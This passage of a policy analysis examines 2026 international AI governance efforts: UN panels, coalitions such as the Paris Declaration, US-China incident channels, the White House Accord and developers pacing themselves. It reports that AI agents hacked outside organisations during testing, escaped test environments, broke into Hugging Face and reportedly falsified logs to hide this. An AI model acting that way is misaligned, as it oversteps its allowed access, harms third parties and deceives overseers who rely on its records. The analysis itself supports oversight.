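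Such a body can still be multi-stakeholder under Raymond and DeNardis's definition, since it brings together states, international organisations and firms. But people harmed by AI have no organisation of their own on it, while companies that sell AI sit beside heads of state. Their exclusion matters less than it would on a safety regulator, because the commission's stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people still offline. The objection would be much stronger if it began to advise on limits for frontier models.

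Discussion can also take the place of rules. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, but these speeches do not require developers to change what they do. A government under pressure at home could cite its attendance at the Dialogue as a reason not to legislate, though there is no direct evidence that any has done so.

Defenders of universal forums reply that smaller groups cannot speak for the countries they leave out. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a response to inequalities of power between governments, and between industry and civil society. It cites the choice of chairs from El Salvador and Estonia as an attempt to reduce the dominance of Western countries. UNRIC's *AI explained* adds that many developing countries depend on AI systems they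 cannot inspect or adapt, so they need some way to influence those who build them.

A universal forum might also connect smaller coalitions. The Center on International Cooperation sees the UN as a place that might eventually bring together agreements among like-minded states and a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Countries that had no part in drafting a safety standard could examine it there, ask for changes and adopt it. This is plausible but has not happened yet, and it requires smaller groups to produce agreements or standards worth connecting.

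### How the UN bodies and the declaration perform

| Test | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Experts from all UN regions, against American opposition | Nearly 170 states and major companies, with a junior American role | 90 countries, including the United States and China |
| Specificity | Clear findings, no duties | No duties | No duties |
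| Verification | Depends on what companies disclose | Nothing to verify | Nothing to verify |
| Durability | Members' terms last until February 2029 | Dates fixed only up to May 2027 | Little reason to leave, since it requires nothing |
| Timing | Two months for the incident brief | Almost 22 months from the decision to the first session | Endorsed at the summit, with no deadlines |

The panel does best, mainly because a scientific body can be useful without binding anyone. It has survived American opposition, although it relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The General Assembly may reconsider both bodies during a review in the session that opens in September 2027, and a majority could then keep them even if the United States objected again.

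Annual meetings are too infrequent for the pace of AI. The panel's first report estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between annual reports. Short briefs can keep up with these changes better than the Dialogue can. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments want reliable evidence before they regulate but may get it too late to act.

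A shared definition of an AI incident is probably the most useful thing governments could agree on by May 2027. The panel observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, and both Bengio and Altman asked the Security Council for better reporting. Governments could adopt a shared definition without agreeing on who should lead in AI, and the United States could use it in its own laws and bilateral deals without accepting a UN regulator.

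## What can willing states and companies do without Washington and Beijing?

In autumn 2026, two coalitions published texts on frontier AI that neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. Political leaders said what they wanted companies and other governments to do in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, published on 21 September. Governments and AI companies made promises of their own in the Paris Declaration of 9 November.

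### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call after a run of safety incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their AI models had hacked other organisations during testing, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts. The first list of signatories, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They made three demands:

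- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

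The demand on companies, which sounds the strictest, needs a law to make testing mandatory, and no signatory promised to pass one. The leaders also did not say how much access evaluators should get. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already suggested giving them access like an employee's.

The signatories could meet only the second demand by themselves. Twenty countries can start sharing incident reports without anyone's permission. But the incidents that prompted the Call all happened at American companies, so the signatories would have little to share unless those companies kept them informed.

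The leaders asked UN members only to "explore" the idea of a new institution. The Call does not create an agency or specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that agency mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the countries furthest ahead, which is a much greater demand.

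*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six important absentees on 22 September: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, so their absence in September was not a settled refusal. The American position was firmer. Two days before the launch, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry (*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

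### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the six governments that the Prime Minister of Canada had listed the day before. It omits all the civil society organisations and Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Both versions call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but only the Dutch version adds "verification".

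The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to responsibility for each actor according to its role, and to sharing information about incidents. Some of these commitments use much stronger verbs than others.

| Subject | Who promises | Key wording | Could an outsider tell if they broke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Everyone | "committed to establishing" | Hardly, without a deadline |
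| Publishing evaluation results | Everyone | "agree to publish" | Partly, but signatories decide which results are too sensitive |
| National safety standards | Everyone | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Yes, where a national authority has set or recognised standards |
| Capabilities and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Only if the concealed risk later came to light |
| Outside evaluation | Developers | "support", "where appropriate" | No |
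| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | Only with access to the company's systems |
| Liability for large-scale harm | Governments | "recognize the need" | No, because they promise nothing |
| Incident reporting | Everyone | "recognize the value" | No, for the same reason |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | Yes, though no date applies |

The promise about shutdown mechanisms is probably the most valuable. It covers training and internal use as well as released products, which matters because OpenAI's agents did their damage during training and tests. But it applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it does not cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's trained refusal to help with harmful requests, but they did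 not promise to prevent it.

The Paris declaration is weaker on incident reporting than one might expect, given that OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the UN Security Council in September for a fast reporting system. The signatories saw value in strengthening existing arrangements and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". On liability, the French presidency's account was firmer than the declaration. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which summarises that account, policymakers committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale harm. In the declaration, they only recognise the need for laws that do so.

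The declaration sets no timetable or penalty. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted the same gap in the French presidency's communiqué. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks teeth, and adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Governments had planned to set such limits at the Seoul summit in 2024, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported.

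The law scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that the statement contains what is needed, but will fail without regulators to follow it up. Few of its clauses would give a regulator much to enforce, but the promises on shutdown mechanisms and whistleblowers are specific enough for a parliament to copy into law, which is more than the New Delhi declaration offers.

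### American companies without their government

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris, but Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and every Chinese developer did not. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but did not sign.

Unlike the UN bodies, the coalition has direct promises, signed by firms that train leading models. A company can install a shutdown mechanism or publish its test results without asking Washington. But it remains subject to American law, and one of the strongest-sounding clauses depends on governments. Developers promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the clause requires nothing of a company whose authorities have done neither.

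The signatories' promises are also weaker because some companies did not sign. If a signatory delays a model to arrange outside tests, a non-signatory such as Google can release one in the meantime. Companies know this, which may explain why the declaration calls for outside evaluation only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

### Access to the European market

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). These powers do not depend on a company's consent, and they apply to Google and Meta as much as to the companies that signed in Paris. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

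AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks governments should use such powers instead of seeking a new treaty. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He argued that the EU and the American government could already hold developers liable under European rules and laws against hacking, and that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would soon end reckless conduct.

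This is right about timing, but less convincing as an alternative to cooperation. European law can reach a foreign developer that wants European customers. It has much less power over a company that trains a dangerous model in the United States or China and uses it only internally. A developer can also release a product late in Europe, or not at all, which hurts European customers too. The EU's resolve is also uncertain, since it has postponed some of the Act's other duties.

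A first test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over agents that had escaped from test environments. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such tests beyond the law's reach. If they are right, the voluntary Paris promise on shutdown mechanisms covers a stage of development that the binding law does not.

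### Expertise, supply chains and reputation

Middle powers also have people who know how to test models. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed that their new AI safety institutes would share evaluation data and work towards compatible testing guidelines. The Paris signatories gave the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a role in making test results comparable between countries. Britain and Japan offered their institutes' expertise at the Paris meeting. Singapore's minister for digital development was pleased that OpenAI had highlighted the work of Singapore's institute in an article on safety standards.

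Companies have a reason to cooperate with a good public institute, because customers are more likely to believe its results than the companies' own. But companies can also turn to private alternatives. In the week before the Call, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for frontier AI, and Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on independent evaluation. A developer that chooses its evaluator can avoid a strict one. The institutes would have more influence if they worked with the European Commission, which has the legal power to examine a model but needs skilled people to do it.

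Supply chains seem to offer more leverage, because several middle powers make things that AI developers cannot do without. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory. In principle, these countries could sell only to developers that accept outside tests. None has threatened to, and restricting sales would hurt their own companies and provoke the United States, which most of them rely on for defence. Japan and South Korea have instead joined an American project to protect AI supply chains.

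That leaves reputation. Once ten chief executives have signed a public promise, journalists and employees can ask whether their companies have kept it. A shared public repository of test results, which the Paris signatories agreed to create, would make that easier to answer. Reputation has no effect on companies that never signed, and it works best for promises that outsiders can check, which are few in the table above.

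Together these four kinds of leverage can affect how companies test, document and sell their models, but they do not give the coalitions control over who trains the next model or how powerful it will be. Adding small members would change little, because the United States and China have most of the computing power. The coalitions have even less influence over military AI, because neither text has a clause on it.

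### What regional forums agree on

Some researchers think this focus on the two powers misses most of what governments are doing. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a University of Cambridge study, examined 327 official documents on AI from 2015 to 2024, drawn from four forums: Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC, 72), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 85), the African Union (99) and the G20 group of large economies (71). A language model sorted the passages by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes further and mapped the connections between them.

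All four forums prioritised the same ten themes, including digital transformation, education, work, gender equality and climate policy. They often chose different methods for the same problem. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favours trials under a regulator's supervision, ASEAN asks those who deploy a system to build in safeguards, and the G20 wants more varied training data. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence" and conclude that countries can cooperate without adopting identical laws.

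The idea is useful, but the study applies it too broadly. The African Union wants states to control data that passes through their networks, while APEC and the G20 want data to flow across borders. Turobov and colleagues accept that no single framework could combine these policies, yet still count them as equivalent because each suits the members' circumstances, a standard that almost any two policies would meet.

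Official documents also record what governments say they care about, which may differ from what they do. The study does not measure whether anyone complied or whether any AI system became safer. Agreement on education or climate policy is not good evidence about frontier AI either. Risks from AI are among the 15 most frequent themes for the African Union and the G20, but not for APEC or ASEAN.

The United States and China are also members of both APEC and the G20, which produced 143 of the 327 documents. The study's figure for these forums' share of the world economy, 62 per cent, is APEC's share, so it includes both powers. The forums are therefore weak evidence of what others can do without Washington and Beijing. They are better evidence that the two powers will attend meetings that others run, and Turobov and colleagues regard the ability to convene such meetings as a form of power. Britain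 will chair the G20 in 2027, when its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use that power to broker a global agreement on AI.

### Could swing states broker a deal?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* assigns a more ambitious role to South Korea, Singapore and India, which it calls "technological swing states": middle powers with technical skill and ties to both sides. Its argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its outputs, and this will remain true. Explanations produced afterwards are often only plausible stories, and different methods can contradict one another.
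2. Regulators must therefore check procedures, such as tests, audits and disclosures. Drug regulators do something similar when they approve a medicine on the strength of clinical trials, without knowing exactly how it works.
3. Authority then moves to whoever runs trusted checks, which would let a third country with a good reputation mediate between the United States and China.

Swing states can use this position to keep their access to both sides' technology by delaying commitments, to align with one power on only some questions, or to translate between rival systems of rules.

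The comparison with medicines supports the second step better than the third. A drug company needs the regulator's approval to sell a medicine, but a developer can train a model in California or Hangzhou without a certificate from Singapore. Procedural checks also cover only the models a developer presents for testing, so they would miss any it kept secret. And a broker whose influence depends on the rivals knowing little about each other has mixed motives for informing them.

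In November 2026, South Korea, Singapore and India all signed an American-led declaration on securing AI supply chains. This makes it harder for any of them to act as a neutral inspector of the chips and data centres that the declaration is meant to protect, though Beijing might still accept a Singaporean laboratory's tests on a narrow technical question.

### Coalitions built around one power

That declaration is part of Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen technology supply chains that the United States founded with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel in December 2025. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, according to VOA (2026). The signatories were the three swing states, the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected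 to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

The signatories agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection, from chips and software to ports and power supplies, and said they would work together against theft and smuggling. They also resolved to set up working groups. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the American announcement, lists five proposed groups, on policies that favour innovation, adoption of AI, supply chains, security hubs, and security and resilience. In these parts of the text, security means keeping technology out of the wrong hands. The proposed subjects do not include external testing or the loss of control over AI, which were the main concerns in Paris.

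China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and outside the UN system. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). The founding agreement promises "extensive consultation" and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The organisation is multilateral, whereas the Paris coalition includes companies.

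| Grouping | Date of list | Signatories | Great power inside | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Neither | Testing, incident reports, a possible UN institution |
| Paris Declaration | 10 November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | Neither government, but American companies | Evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports |
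| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 countries | United States | Supply chains and protection of technology |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 31 July 2026 | At least 36 countries | China | Development and cooperation |

Both powers offer members concrete benefits, or at least the hope of them. Pax Silica offers a place in the American supply chain, and the Shanghai organisation offers poorer countries help with AI development. The Call and the Paris Declaration mostly offer safety, which outsiders can enjoy without joining.

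### Do coalitions ease the rivalry or harden it?

Some evidence suggests that countries are dividing into camps. In February 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate* urged the EU to develop joint governance with Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea. By November 2026 Brazil and Indonesia had joined China's organisation, while India, Japan and South Korea had signed the American declaration. None of the five was among the first signatories of the Call, and only Japan had signed in Paris.

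The language is also hardening. In San Francisco the signatories criticised "non-market policies and practices", a phrase that American officials usually apply to China. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) presents the Shanghai organisation and American export controls as two divergent paths for AI governance. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) links the organisation to Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards.

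Such groupings could create the mistaken beliefs that start a race in the assurance game. If the Chinese government sees ten countries organise to protect American supply chains, it may conclude that the United States intends to race, and American officials could conclude the same about China from the grouping in Shanghai.

But some states have joined more than one camp. Kazakhstan's minister for AI signed the Shanghai agreement in July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and its president signed the Call in September. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call and the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department has said Pax Silica is not meant to isolate any one country. The two powers also stayed in direct contact despite the rivalry between groups. When the San Francisco Declaration appeared, American and Chinese officials were preparing for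 a meeting between their presidents four days later, and Mao said the two sides were still in touch about it.

There is no sign yet that the Call or the Paris Declaration has changed what either great power does. Their members are most likely to ease the rivalry by producing technical tools that both sides can use, such as a test for dangerous cyber abilities. Countries with ties to both camps, such as Kazakhstan, could then propose the same test in Shanghai.

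## Do deals among fewer actors work better?

The United States and China, which signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration, made a deal with each other in September 2026. Four days after announcing it, the American government made another with six technology companies. By the end of November, two leading developers had proposed limits on their own work. All these arrangements involve people who can directly change how companies build frontier AI, but most have no detailed text, inspector or penalty.

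### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

China's foreign ministry confirmed in May 2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September, just after talks in New York with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an American proposal that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Business Standard, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

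On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, the administration announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the administration did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. The status of the deal was also unclear. A week later, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the system as something the United States would propose.

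In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command of them. But he told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences.

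The incident channel was not operational in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel has opened.

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations will allow. In a discussion that VOA reported, he said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, a race is most likely when two states that fear each other are nearly level.

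### What an incident channel needs

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before a channel could work, companies would have to report serious incidents to their own government, and the two governments would have to agree on which ones to pass on. Each side would probably also need technical staff for the job. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but only if it protects sensitive information.

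Domestic reporting comes first because a government cannot warn its rival about an accident it has not heard of. In the United States, state laws impose the existing duties to report critical incidents, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

It is hard to set the threshold for reporting an incident. Triolo expects it to cover AI agents that gain unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The choice would have mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but injured nobody and did little economic damage. Washington would have had to report the incident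 under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's, even though it helped persuade the head of Anthropic that AI development must slow down.

Technical staff matter because the two governments may disagree about what happened. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A minister could hardly prove by telephone which had occurred. Engineers might prove it by comparing records, though OpenAI's agents reportedly falsified logs to hide what they had done. A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident.

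Secrecy may be the largest obstacle, because reporting that an agent has escaped also reveals what the agent can do and how poor its developer's security was. After Chernobyl, governments accepted a duty of early notification partly because radiation makes a serious accident hard to hide, but a company may be able to hide a breach for months.

### An unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua,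 in which Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that "AI remains under human control".

Bessent also described the understanding more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A rule that covers only the launch of major operations would allow a ship's defences to fire at an incoming missile by themselves, which would be banned if a person had to take part in every military decision.

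It is also unclear what "involved" means, since an officer who approves whatever a system recommends is in a sense involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

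Vagueness has helped these two leaders before. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. An ambiguous promise is easier to make but impossible to verify. The Shenzhen understanding may still be worth having, because neither leader wants software to start a war and each has reason to worry that the other's armed forces might let that happen. But the generals on either side would need something in writing before they could rely on the understanding.

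### New restrictions on chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. The new rule restricts exports to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). It also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for licences to buy advanced chips, because American officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the talks with Beijing, wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

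Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) reports these figures and describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off new technology restrictions while China supplied critical minerals. China's foreign ministry said the rule "runs counter to the consensus" between the countries and promised "necessary measures" in response.

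The leaders met anyway, so the quarrel over hardware has not ended the talks on safety. Keeping the two subjects apart probably helped. But Chinese officials deciding whether to report an embarrassing accident will surely ask whether Washington might use it to justify the next restriction. American officials will similarly worry about revealing weaknesses to a rival they accuse of smuggling.

### The White House Accord

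On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They should also stop it from hacking other systems.
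- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Google, Meta and xAI had not signed in Paris, so the Accord covers the leading American developers better than the Paris Declaration does. The Accord also has dates for implementation. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the January date, they "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

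Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. Judging the audit is harder because, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the Accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose an auditor that suits it, and the findings go to its own board. None of the four layers requires companies to report incidents to the government, so the Accord does not provide the domestic reporting that the channel with Beijing needs.

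The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories promised to carry out the controls "regardless of whether this is required" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026) and accepted that it may make sense to turn them into law as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring note that President Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from a similar group of companies in 2023. Those promises did not prevent the incidents of 2026, although the models of 2023 were far less capable.

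The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which carries a legal risk. Competitors who agree to sell less or release products later may break competition law even if their motive is safety. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development.

### Can developers restrain themselves?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the improvement of AI models, mainly because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggested that companies first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but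 Amodei accepted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

On 30 November Anthropic's CEO announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

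*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest competitor. But a delay that is a large sacrifice for one company may make little difference to the world if its competitors keep training.

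Outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But it acknowledges that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing to go public, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Embedded evaluators could in principle check such claims. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect.

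OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it described as having a "real competitive cost". According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it cites this disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind competitors. On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the criteria for the first would focus on whether people can reliably monitor the model.

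Such limits need a common measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another:

- The geometric mean of the two probabilities is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4.
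- Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, so here it is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

Better models have lower perplexity, so companies could agree not to go below a certain value until they had shown that their safeguards worked. They would all need to measure perplexity on the same text and in the same way.

However, perplexity could fail to reflect some dangerous progress. A company at the limit could use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to make its model much better at long tasks or hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

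According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations. This would partly solve this problem, but companies could then argue about which evaluation counts. The proposal has already had a useful result, OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity over time even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

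### One country far ahead

A country could also try to stay so far ahead that it needs no agreement with its rivals. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks doing so would help China catch up. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, supports strict export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

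A large lead makes it easier to be careful. A developer can spend months on testing and still finish first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is only a week ahead. The leading country also does not have to trust its rival or inspect the rival's data centres. thezvi considers the companies' current precautions "woefully inadequate" but thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable ones.

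However, a lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of the extra time for safety. Amodei estimates that American models are usually at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The Straits Times reported that Trump cited preserving that lead as a reason for his reluctance to add new guardrails. A government that thinks every month of caution helps China may never consider its lead long enough to slow down for safety. A lead also does not protect against accidents at home, and the known break-ins by AI agents in 2026 began at American companies.

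The main objection is that seeking a decisive lead intensifies the race. A Chinese government that would accept mutual restraint has less reason to offer it if Washington says openly that it intends to win. Barnett explains that neither country can then easily stop, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and that lasting restraint of almost any kind therefore needs verification on both sides.

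Export controls might eventually make that verification harder. A few factories now produce almost all advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track. Barnett warns that tracking would become much harder if production spread. The day after the American rule came out, shares in China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, rose by as much as 9 per cent, as investors bet on demand for domestic chips. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in making them. If so, the controls prolong the American lead for now, and any harm to verification will come later.

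### Speed, leverage and scrutiny

| Test | US-China dialogue and channel | White House Accord | Developers' own limits | National lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Both great powers, but no companies or other states | Six American companies and their government | One company at a time so far | One country |
| Specificity | Weak: no definition of an incident | Mixed: clear dates, but companies work out the controls | Clear for Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, still a proposal for OpenAI's limits | No commitments |
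| Verification | None agreed | Auditors whom the companies choose | Very limited | None |
| Durability | Depends on two leaders | Depends on goodwill | A company can change its mind | Lasts until a rival catches up |
| Timing | Announced within days, not operational seven weeks later | First deadline after three months | Immediate, but competitors can keep training | Immediate, but only useful if the leader slows down |

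Small deals do best on participation, because they include the two governments and most of the companies that the broad coalitions lack. They are also quick to announce. The White House went from Bessent's proposal to an agreement on an incident channel in five days, whereas the UN took almost 22 months to hold its first Global Dialogue. Putting the channel into operation has been much slower, since somebody must still define an incident, find staff and obtain reports from companies, even when few countries are involved.

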